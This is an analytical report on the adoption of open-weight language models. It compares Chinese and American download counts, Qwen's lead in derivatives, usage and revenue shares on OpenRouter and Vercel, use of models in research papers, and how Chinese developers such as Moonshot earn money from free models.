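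The six-month version fits Hugging Face's numbers better. Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion for 2026 and the 750 million downloads that Praas and colleagues found for the smaller Qwen2.5 models in 2025 add up to 2.8 billion. If 3 billion is the total for all time, that leaves only about 200 million for Qwen's other models, earlier years and every other platform. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* treated the gap between 3 billion and 2.045 billion as a sign that Alibaba had overstated its lead, but the two figures don't cover the same platforms and may not cover the same months.

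A total of 10 billion downloads is possible if MIIT counts every request on every platform, including ModelScope, but nobody outside the ministry can check it. Even if the figure is correct, it can't support a ranking, because it is a total for China alone over an unstated number of years, and MIIT has published no US total on the same basis.

### Counts since the speech

Later figures suggest that the Chinese lead has grown. According to CCPIT's article, Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026 up to mid-August. For the US to match Qwen alone, other American developers would have needed 1.4 billion downloads in the same months. That is very unlikely, since Lambert and Brand counted a combined 106 million downloads for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the most successful recent American releases, from their launch in 2025 to late May 2026.

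These figures cover individual companies and don't give national shares. Lambert's publication Interconnects now runs a dashboard that updates downloads by region every day. *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, which announced it, gives no totals but presents the gap between the US and China as one of the main things the dashboard shows. Daily figures should make it easier to check whether an official claim about "the past year" was true when it was made.

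### Is Li's sentence true?

The published counts support the claim for large language models on Hugging Face. Chinese companies' models were downloaded more than any other country's, whether "last year" means calendar year 2025 or the twelve months before the speech. The claim could also mean that the most downloaded model family from any company was Chinese, and the data fit that reading too. That family was Qwen when repeated requests are counted, though DeepSeek's models were downloaded more than Qwen's in the year to August 2025 when those requests are excluded.

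The claim is probably true worldwide, but it is unproven because nobody has published a ranking that includes ModelScope and other platforms. Adding them would most likely increase China's lead, since developers in mainland China have trouble reaching Hugging Face and use Chinese platforms instead.

The evidence supports only the rank Li gave. It doesn't establish that Chinese models account for most model downloads worldwide. They do in Lambert and Brand's selection of language models, but not in the broader counts.

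## Which models produce the lead?

China's lead depends on one company, Alibaba. By March 2026, its Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads that Lambert and Brand counted for Chinese language models on Hugging Face, or 82%. Without Qwen, China would have had about 208 million downloads, compared with 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe.

Removing Qwen from China's total but leaving in the largest American family skews the comparison against China. Meta's Llama had 476 million downloads, about two thirds of the American total. Without Qwen and Llama, the two countries have nearly the same number of downloads.

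| Downloads by March 2026, in millions | All models | Largest family | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,150 | 942 (Qwen) | 208 |
| United States | 723 | 476 (Llama) | 247 |

By this count, Chinese companies also needed Alibaba's Qwen models to rank first in the year that the minister, Li Lecheng, was describing. Other Chinese models had been downloaded 208 million times since late 2023, so they can't have added more than that between March 2025 and February 2026, while American models added 546 million.

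Longpre and colleagues' deduplicated count puts DeepSeek ahead of Qwen. China's lead in that count was so narrow that removing either one's downloads would almost certainly have erased it.

Much of Qwen's total is also recent. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. Over the next six months, Qwen added 617 million and Llama added 152 million.

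In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the 71.2 million of eight other leading developers combined. In December 2025, the totals were 87.5 million and 61.3 million. Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 in February probably widened the gap. Lambert and Brand call the eight the "next" major organisations, but their list for December leaves out Google, whose 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model alone had 36.5 million downloads by May 2026. Including Google would narrow the gap.

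### Why people download Qwen so often

Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to a company statement that Rai quoted. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Qwen as a family covering many sizes and tasks, which developers reuse as a component, rather than as a single flagship. *State of Open Models in 2026*, a commentary by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, says the practical benefit is that a developer can start with a small model on a local machine and move to a large hosted one without leaving the family.

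Small models account for most of the downloads. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3-0.6B takes up about 0.6 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, takes up more than a thousand times as much and needs a rack of expensive chips. Lambert and Brand write that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because engineers load small models in automated tests.

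Six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, including their compressed versions. OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three of Alibaba's Chinese rivals (Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu) had 32.8 million combined.

Those six models still made up only about a fifth of Qwen's downloads that month. Older Qwen models remain popular. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in September 2024, had 175 million downloads by 23 May 2026. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes as of that date.

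| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Developer | Downloads | Qwen models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 million | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Alibaba | 206.8 million | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 152.4 million | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 68.3 million | 4 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Meta | 21.6 million | 3 |
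| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 37.8 million | 4 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 million | 1 |

American models rank first in four of the seven size classes, covering the range from 7 to 250 billion parameters. Qwen leads only the two smallest classes, but it holds 27 of the 70 ranked places, and no American family is spread nearly as widely.

### Models built on Qwen

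Developers also download Qwen to build on it. In February 2026, Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives of the models that Lambert and Brand track, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand see the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 as the turning point.

A developer has to download a base model to adapt it, and the resulting derivative can lead to many more downloads of the base if it is an adapter. An adapter is a small file that holds only the changes to the original weights, so everyone who runs it also needs the original. Derivatives released as complete models don't add to Qwen's download count in this way.

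Later counts show steady growth. Hugging Face's summer report of August 2026, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the platform. That is 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and Google's had 82,506. Developers were adding roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Hugging Face published its autumn report on 30 November. A Chinese news account of it, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), puts the number at more than 170,000, about what that daily rate would produce.

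Alibaba itself counts more than 300,000 derivatives. *China Daily* gives both figures and says the smaller one covers only Hugging Face. The rest would have to be on other platforms, such as ModelScope, unless Alibaba defines a derivative more loosely.

Many derivatives are just the original model in another file format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the summer report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the format for running models on personal computers. Qwen published only 54 of them. If Hugging Face's total includes these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Lambert and Brand exclude them, so their 69% is better evidence that developers choose Qwen for new work.

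American companies also build on Chinese models, including very large ones. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the Tencent technology news service's account of the summer report, covers American open models with more than 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026. Most were adapted, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original model of that size.

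Permissive licences make this easier. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters in the summer report, 81% had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size. These licences let anyone modify, redistribute and sell the model. But Alibaba doesn't always use them. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, under Qwen's own licence.

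### DeepSeek and the largest models

DeepSeek leads among the largest models, where Qwen is weakest. It had 47% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted for models with more than 250 billion parameters, and five of the ten most downloaded models in that class by May 2026. Three others were also Chinese, from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The remaining two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

This class adds little to the national total. Its ten most downloaded models had 119 million downloads combined, while Alibaba's small Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct alone had 207 million. DeepSeek's total for models of all sizes was 128 million in January 2026, when it overtook the French company Mistral.

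Chinese developers other than Alibaba mostly rely on large models. In 2026, models with more than 70 billion parameters accounted for nearly all of MiniMax's downloads on Hugging Face, 88% of Moonshot's and 55% of DeepSeek's, according to 腾讯科技. The share was 14% for Nvidia, 9% for Meta and close to zero for Google and Microsoft. Models of that size had only 3% of all downloads that year, so a company that specialises in them will rank low however good its models are. theCUBE Research calculates that Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the best-known open-weight models.

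### Comparing models of the same size

To judge large models more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). It compares a model's downloads with those of similar-sized models at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads of model m in the t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the benchmark for its size class, b. To set it, Lambert and Brand take about 20 of the most popular models in the class and use the tenth-highest download count at t days. They chose tenth place over the average because a single hit can badly distort an average. If the benchmark would fall as t increases, they keep the earlier, higher value. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the benchmark.

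Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release. The benchmark for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so Qwen's score was 2.4 million ÷ 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only slightly more downloads at the same age, 2.7 million, but the benchmark for its size class was about 207,000, so it scored 13.1.

By this measure, some American models do very well. At 180 days after release, gpt-oss-120b still scored 20.3. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 19.4 after 14 days and 11.0 after 60. Lambert and Brand conclude that American models are relatively popular long after release.

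That conclusion is based on few models, and gpt-oss-120b had weak competition. It had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while the runner-up in its class had 6.1 million. Chinese models have also had high scores. Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20.2 after 30 days, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days.

Lambert and Brand's main example of a Chinese disappointment, DeepSeek-V3.2, is doubtful. It scored only 0.59 after 90 days, with 648,000 downloads. But their list for 23 May, when the model was less than 180 days old, shows 16 million. Either its downloads rose sharply after the first 90 days or one of the figures is wrong. If the 16 million is right, the model was by then far ahead of its benchmark of about 1.1 million.

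Chinese releases scored very differently on Interconnects' index in September 2026. After seven days, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 4.09 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 3.39. A preview of Tencent's Hy4 scored 0.06, with about 6,400 downloads in total.

### Old models and new ones

Hugging Face's summer report covers models of every kind, and small models dominate its download count even more. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads since records began, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 腾讯科技. In Lambert and Brand's selection of language models, those with 7 to 9 billion parameters have the largest share of downloads, at 34%.

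Most of the difference comes from old models that do one job inside other software. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about three quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. Thirteen of that year's 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022, and none from 2026. Qwen's small models are popular, but most of the 83% comes from other models.

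Downloads are also highly concentrated. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of the models (about 44,000 of 2.96 million) had 99.2% of the downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 each. Even if all 44,000 were Qwen derivatives, more than 100,000 other Qwen derivatives would have almost no downloads. The number of derivatives therefore shows how many people experiment with Qwen, but hardly any of the derivatives are widely downloaded.

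A popular launch also doesn't mean many downloads. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the platform, according to 凤凰网. But only one model in the summer report was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

American companies released several new open-weight models in the second half of 2026, but they have had little effect on the totals so far. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Meta's Muse Glimmer, both with about 30 billion parameters, came out in August. By the autumn report, more than three months later, Nemotron had 2.44 million downloads and Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million. Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3.5-35B had 5 million after 30 days, although that figure combines several file formats and the American figures may not.

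### Alibaba's 3 billion downloads

In August 2026, news reports that Qwen had reached 3 billion downloads disagreed about the period covered. Rai gave it as six months, while *China Daily* said the figure was for all time and all platforms. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, also gave the period as six months and attributed the figure to Hugging Face, which is almost certainly a mistake. Hugging Face's own count was 2.045 billion, which covered only downloads from its platform in 2026.

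The 3 billion figure is slightly more likely to cover six months than all time, because Qwen probably had nearly 3 billion all-time downloads on Hugging Face alone. If 3 billion were the all-time total across every platform, few of those downloads could have come from ModelScope. That total would also be hard to reconcile with the figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models, which 人民日报 attributes to MIIT.

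The wording suggests an all-time total rather than a six-month one. The other figures in Alibaba's statement, for models released and derivatives, cover Qwen's whole history, and a company would normally count downloads over the same period. Rai also wrote that the models had "accumulated" the downloads, which fits a running total better. Without a breakdown from Alibaba, this can't be confirmed.

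The headline comparison of Qwen with Google and Meta was uneven because it included Qwen's downloads from all platforms but only Hugging Face downloads for the other two. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about five times as many downloads as Google in 2026 and nine times as many as Meta.

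## Do downloads show that the models are used?

Downloads show fairly well which open-weight models developers choose to work with. They are a poor guide to how much of the world's AI use involves Chinese models, or to who earns money from it. Chinese models also lead among open-weight models on other measures, but which Chinese company is ahead depends on the measure. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, still earn most of the revenue.

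Nobody has a complete record of AI use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their usage figures private, and a model that runs on a company's own server leaves no public trace. The evidence comes from services that pass developers' requests to AI models, from a survey of developers and from scientific papers.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model handles. The count includes both the text users send and the text the model generates. It is better evidence of use than a download count because a model has to run to handle tokens.

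Lambert and Brand report that, among leading open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave them data on only the ten most used open models each month, so the percentages exclude closed models and less popular open ones.

Chinese models have a much smaller share of use when closed models are included. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open models averaged 13% of weekly tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. Their share was as low as 1.2% at the start and reached nearly 30% in some later weeks. The two studies are compatible, because open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and 72.7% of a third is about 24%.

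Xinhua claimed that Chinese models began to overtake American ones on OpenRouter in February 2026, counting both open and closed models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI still had 62% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 19 January. Either developers switched to Chinese models within weeks, or Xinhua compared only the models at the top of the ranking.

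Later reports do count that way. 人民日报 reported 119.1 trillion tokens for Chinese models in the week of 9–15 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a 6.7% fall to 111.16 trillion the following week, counting only the six Chinese models in the top nine. The 119.1 trillion figure almost certainly covers only top-ranked models too.

By then China's lead no longer depended on the method. All the models on OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens that week, so the six Chinese models handled 53% of the total. They would have been ahead even if every other model had been American. It was China's 30th week in a row in first place, so the run began around the start of May. If Xinhua's February comparison used the same count, the US must have regained the lead at least once between February and May.

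The Chinese total depends heavily on one model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 handled about 65 trillion tokens that week, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). That was 31% of all tokens on OpenRouter. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed the same model at 77.8 trillion, down 28% in a week. The drop of about 30 trillion tokens was larger than the combined 19 trillion handled by the three American models in November's top nine.

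### How representative is OpenRouter?

Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data but decided against it. They write in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that its users and selection of models are limited, and that its figures are skewed towards models that developers can't easily get elsewhere through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A company that wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in OpenRouter's data. Longpre and colleagues consider filtered downloads by far the most reliable measure of adoption.

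Other researchers have found similar problems with OpenRouter's data. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, observed that a few models and apps dominate the platform, so one popular app could noticeably shift each country's share by changing its default model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that creative roleplay was unusually popular, which is not typical of business use. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models.

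Nagle and Yue expect OpenRouter to overstate the popularity of open models, because it attracts people who like to switch between models. It also misses open models that organisations run on their own machines, which would make it understate their popularity. Nagle and Yue think the overstatement is probably larger.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge that download counts are imperfect, but say that all the available usage data correlate strongly with them and show the same trends and a similar distribution. They don't publish a correlation coefficient, and the claim is only partly convincing. The national trend does match, since Chinese models overtook American ones in both downloads and tokens during 2025.

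Companies' shares of usage are quite different from their shares of downloads. Qwen had most of the Chinese downloads, but DeepSeek's open models handled 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, compared with Qwen's 5.6 trillion. Xiaomi's share of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's data rose from zero to 27.2% within about a month of MiMo-V2-Flash's release, with no comparable jump in downloads. The share held by Meta's Llama fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that no Llama model was still in the top ten, but people kept downloading Llama by the million.

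These mismatches are mostly due to model size. People usually reach very large models through a hosting company, but often run small ones on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count their use. Qwen therefore does better in download counts, and DeepSeek in token counts.

Counting tokens also favors models that write more to complete the same task. According to Taboga, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, wrote about 130 million tokens in a standard set of tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Counting requests instead can change the ranking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Google led OpenRouter by weekly requests for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026. China had already been ahead of the US in tokens for three months.

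### Closed models' share of use and revenue

A common estimate that closed models have about 80% of usage and 95% of revenue comes from Nagle and Yue, who used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. In those months, open models averaged 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue.

Nagle and Yue didn't have sales records, so they estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its lowest listed price. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token as closed ones, so they accounted for a fifth of the tokens but only about 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's brought in $76,000.

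The 80% figure is out of date. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article from MIT's business school, gives it in the present tense and dates the data only further down. By the week of 20 July 2026, the closed models of the four big American labs had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Taboga. Their weekly tokens had nearly tripled since January, but the platform's total had grown almost eightfold.

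The revenue half of the estimate has held up better. Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) compares tokens with spending at list prices.

| Models | Period | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 20.7% | 4.2% |
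| Open-weight models on Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic's models on Vercel | July 2026 | 30% | 65% |

Vercel's open-weight figures cover only four companies, all Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens at a sixteenth of the average price, so it accounted for a little over 1% of spending. Most of the recent growth in spending on open-weight models went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

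People are starting to use Chinese models for some of the more lucrative tasks. 陈 reported that in November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1% of the spending on writing software to a specification, the most lucrative type of task on OpenRouter. It was second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which received 22%.

Nagle and Yue can't tell from their data why so many customers paid more for closed models, some of which scored worse than cheaper open ones. They suggest the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. They also need software that connects the model to their own systems, enough computers to answer quickly, and a supplier they can hold to a contract. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, for example, it couldn't meet demand and had to stop taking new subscribers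 for a time.

Price can still outweigh all this. Taboga cites reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Developers and companies

Open models look much stronger when measured by number of developers than by spending. In Mozilla's 2026 survey with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Developers also used open models for slightly more purposes on average, 5.1 compared with 4.6 for closed models.

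The survey counts a developer who tried a model on a laptop the same as one whose product sends it a million requests a day. Mozilla also looked at whether models had reached production, meaning that real customers or staff depend on them. Among 954 professional developers, open models were 12 percentage points behind closed ones. Larger companies were better at getting closed models into production, but no better with open models.

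Mozilla blames the tools used to run open models, not the models' ability. Its survey answers mostly support this. Of 1,411 respondents, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said that the models didn't perform well enough. However, Mozilla campaigns for open software, and developers who had rejected open models as too weak may have been less likely to answer questions about running them.

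The headline figures don't distinguish Chinese models from other open ones, so they can't confirm China's lead. They do suggest why a download may not lead to lasting use. Developers download a model to start evaluating it, and many projects don't continue past evaluation.

Companies' own traffic shows a similar gap between trying a model and relying on it. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June 2026. These models handled 29% of all Vercel's tokens that month, so a minority of customers probably used them very heavily. Their share of tokens reached a single-day record of 62% on 22 August.

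### Which models researchers use

Scientific papers offer a check that doesn't depend on any platform's traffic. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21.3 million full-text papers for the names of language models. Many matches were for other meanings of names like Falcon and Gemini, and many were in papers that mentioned a model without using it. Dunivin trained classifiers, small models that sort text, to remove both kinds of match. Another classifier removed statements disclosing that AI had helped write the paper.

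Excluding papers that only mentioned a language model left 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used one as a research tool or studied one. In tests, the classifier that made this distinction was right about 89% of the time.

Dunivin divides the papers by whether they use one family of models or several. Authors who use only one have usually picked it for a task, such as sorting survey answers. Those who use several are often comparing models, so they may include a family just because readers expect it.

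| Share of papers, January–June 2026 | One family used | Several families used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI's closed models) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Papers that use only one model family are the better test of preference. GPT's share of these papers has fallen from 80.9% in 2023 but is still twice Qwen's. Among open-weight models, Qwen is far ahead, and Chinese families together account for 60.5% of the choices. That is close to China's 62% share of language model downloads in the year before Li spoke. Repeated downloads don't affect the paper count, because each paper counts once however often its authors loaded the model.

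Qwen's lead over DeepSeek in research papers is also much closer to the download figures than to OpenRouter's. Researchers often need to run a model on their own machines, retrain it or study its inner workings, and small models suit all three purposes. In this respect, researchers resemble the people who download models from Hugging Face, but not the average AI user. Publication takes time, so papers from early 2026 partly reflect choices made in 2025.

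### How global is the lead?

If people mostly use models from their own region, as Hugging Face found, some of China's worldwide lead comes from its very large home market. Hugging Face says developers choose regional models because they prefer ones that handle their own language well and suit their technical needs.

Dunivin's study is the best evidence on this because it links the choice of model to where the authors work. It compares papers that use a single model family, adjusting for date and field. In 2026, 37.1% of papers whose first or last author was at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Open-weight models from other countries were twice as common in that second group, at 18.5%.

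In science, China's lead among open-weight models seems to come from researchers in China. Use elsewhere has still grown, from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2%. Papers with a Chinese-named author outside China were in between, at 15.4%. Dunivin uses names only as a rough sign of a possible connection to China, since they don't show nationality.

Missing data could change these estimates. Dunivin could find the country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026 that used only one model family, compared with 77.1% of all such papers since 2023. The gaps are concentrated among recent papers by authors with Chinese names, so filling them would probably not make Qwen's users look more international.

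Total use is probably even more concentrated in China. Daily use in the country has passed 500 trillion tokens, according to People's Daily. OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion a day worldwide in mid-November 2026, about one seventeenth as much. The Chinese total includes closed models, and nobody outside China can check how officials calculate it.

Hugging Face's download counts may underrepresent users in China, because the site is hard to reach from the mainland. But without public data on where downloads come from, outsiders can't tell how much of China's lead comes from foreign demand.

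### What a download lead predicts

Downloads are a good predictor of which models developers will build on. Qwen leads in both downloads and new derivatives, and researchers use it more than any other open-weight family. Downloads and derivatives are linked partly because developers need a copy of a model to adapt it.

Download counts are a poor predictor of revenue. Alibaba dominates downloads of Chinese models, yet it isn't among the four companies whose sales Vercel counts as open-weight. A small model that customers run for free on their own computers may be very useful without earning its developer anything.

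Download counts are also a poor measure of end users, because most people use AI through a chatbot or inside another product and never download a model. The token counts don't solve this problem, since Nagle and Yue's data exclude chatbot subscriptions, which they describe as a significant part of the AI economy.

A download ranking can't show China's share of all AI use. It leaves out any use of OpenAI's most popular models, which people can't download because the company doesn't release their weights.

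## Why do Chinese companies release their models, and can they afford to continue?

Chinese companies release their models mainly to reach customers who would otherwise ignore them or refuse to send them data. A release earns nothing by itself, so each company has to make money another way. Alibaba rents out computing power through its cloud business. Start-ups such as Moonshot sell access to the same models they give away, a business that the technology newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) calls "far from proven". Alibaba can probably afford to keep releasing models. The start-ups are in a weaker position, and some already attach conditions to their largest models.

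### The turn after DeepSeek's R1

Before 2025, Chinese AI companies disagreed about openness. Alibaba released its Qwen models, but Baidu and MiniMax favoured closed ones, and Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and it attracted worldwide attention.

Hugging Face measured what followed by counting new repositories, the folders that hold models on its site. Baidu went from none in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. Developers often create a separate repository for each size or version of a model, so these counts are a better measure of how active the companies became than of how much they gave away. ByteDance, for example, releases selected components and competes mainly through its apps, including the chatbot Doubao,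 which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. Tencent first built DeepSeek's model into its consumer products and stepped up its own releases only from May 2025.

R1 also changed how companies licensed their models. DeepSeek had published its previous model, V3, under its own licence, but it released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) credits this with persuading many Chinese developers to adopt the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence that year.

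Meta's Llama models were losing popularity at the same time. They had dominated Hugging Face's list of most-liked models, but within a year R1 was at the top and the list had become much more international. Llama's share of new derivatives had been falling since August 2024, so Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, can't have started the decline, but it didn't win developers back either.

### What the companies get in return

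Alibaba uses free models to sell cloud services. A developer who starts with a small Qwen model on a laptop may later rent Alibaba's servers to run a larger one. Hugging Face reports that Alibaba develops its models, chips and cloud platform as a single system, so more Qwen users could mean more demand for its chips and cloud platform. The plan's weakness is that developers can rent servers from Amazon instead.

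Start-ups have more to gain from reputation. According to Interconnected, Moonshot's closed first model did so badly that it decided to publish the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the US had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its models were good and cheap. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Attention can attract investors as well as customers. Hugging Face cites market reports that Moonshot raised about $500 million by the end of 2025, and Z.ai and MiniMax announced plans to go public soon after releasing their most advanced open models.

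Reputation presumably helps with hiring too, but the evidence is indirect. Papers by ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and the Qwen team are among the most popular on Hugging Face, and researchers often prefer employers that let them publish.

Open weights also help developers reach foreign customers who don't trust a Chinese supplier with their data, because these customers can run the model on their own machines. But the developer then earns nothing from them.

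Outside developers may improve a model after its release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 models that other people had made from them, using six tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions. In every size class, the best adapted models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, and the gains were largest among small models. Picking the best of many attempts favours lucky scores and models tuned to the tests, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The original developer doesn't automatically get the improvements, because the MIT and Apache licences don't require anyone to share them.

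Free weights can also force rivals to lower their prices. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of running it. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Some of that drop must come from better chips and more efficient software rather than Chinese releases. Lowering everyone's prices makes more sense for Alibaba, which earns money elsewhere, than for Moonshot, which depends on what it can charge for its models.

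### How Moonshot earns money from a free model

Moonshot sells a new model before giving it away. It offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026, then published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte package, eleven days later on 27 July. It did the same with K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, with a gap of twelve days.

After that, Moonshot's income depends on who runs the model. At launch, K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a customer who sends the model 1 million tokens and gets 200,000 back pays $6.

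| Who runs K3 | Who collects the $6 | What Moonshot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Moonshot | $6, minus the cost of computing |
| A large cloud company | The cloud company | Whatever share the two companies agreed |
| The customer, on its own machines | Nobody | Nothing |

Moonshot's share in the second case comes from a new licence. The K2 licence of July 2025 required only that very successful products display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that, under K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months.

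Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company is above this threshold, and expects Moonshot to get a share of their K3 revenue. The size of that share isn't public. When the weights came out, seven providers were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Having to pay Moonshot would make it harder for them to charge less, although they may just have found customers willing to pay full price.

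This arrangement suits Moonshot because it couldn't meet the demand for K3 by itself, and other companies' machines can serve the customers it turns away. But the US government can prohibit a contract with Moonshot more easily than a free download.

*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) makes the business sound more settled. It lists cloud services, platforms for AI agents and fine-tuning as ways to earn money from open models, but gives no revenue figures.

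### Did US chip controls push China towards openness?

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some argue that this pushed Chinese companies towards releasing their models. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide loses less by letting others run its models. Chinese users also have a reason to prefer models that no foreign supplier can switch off.

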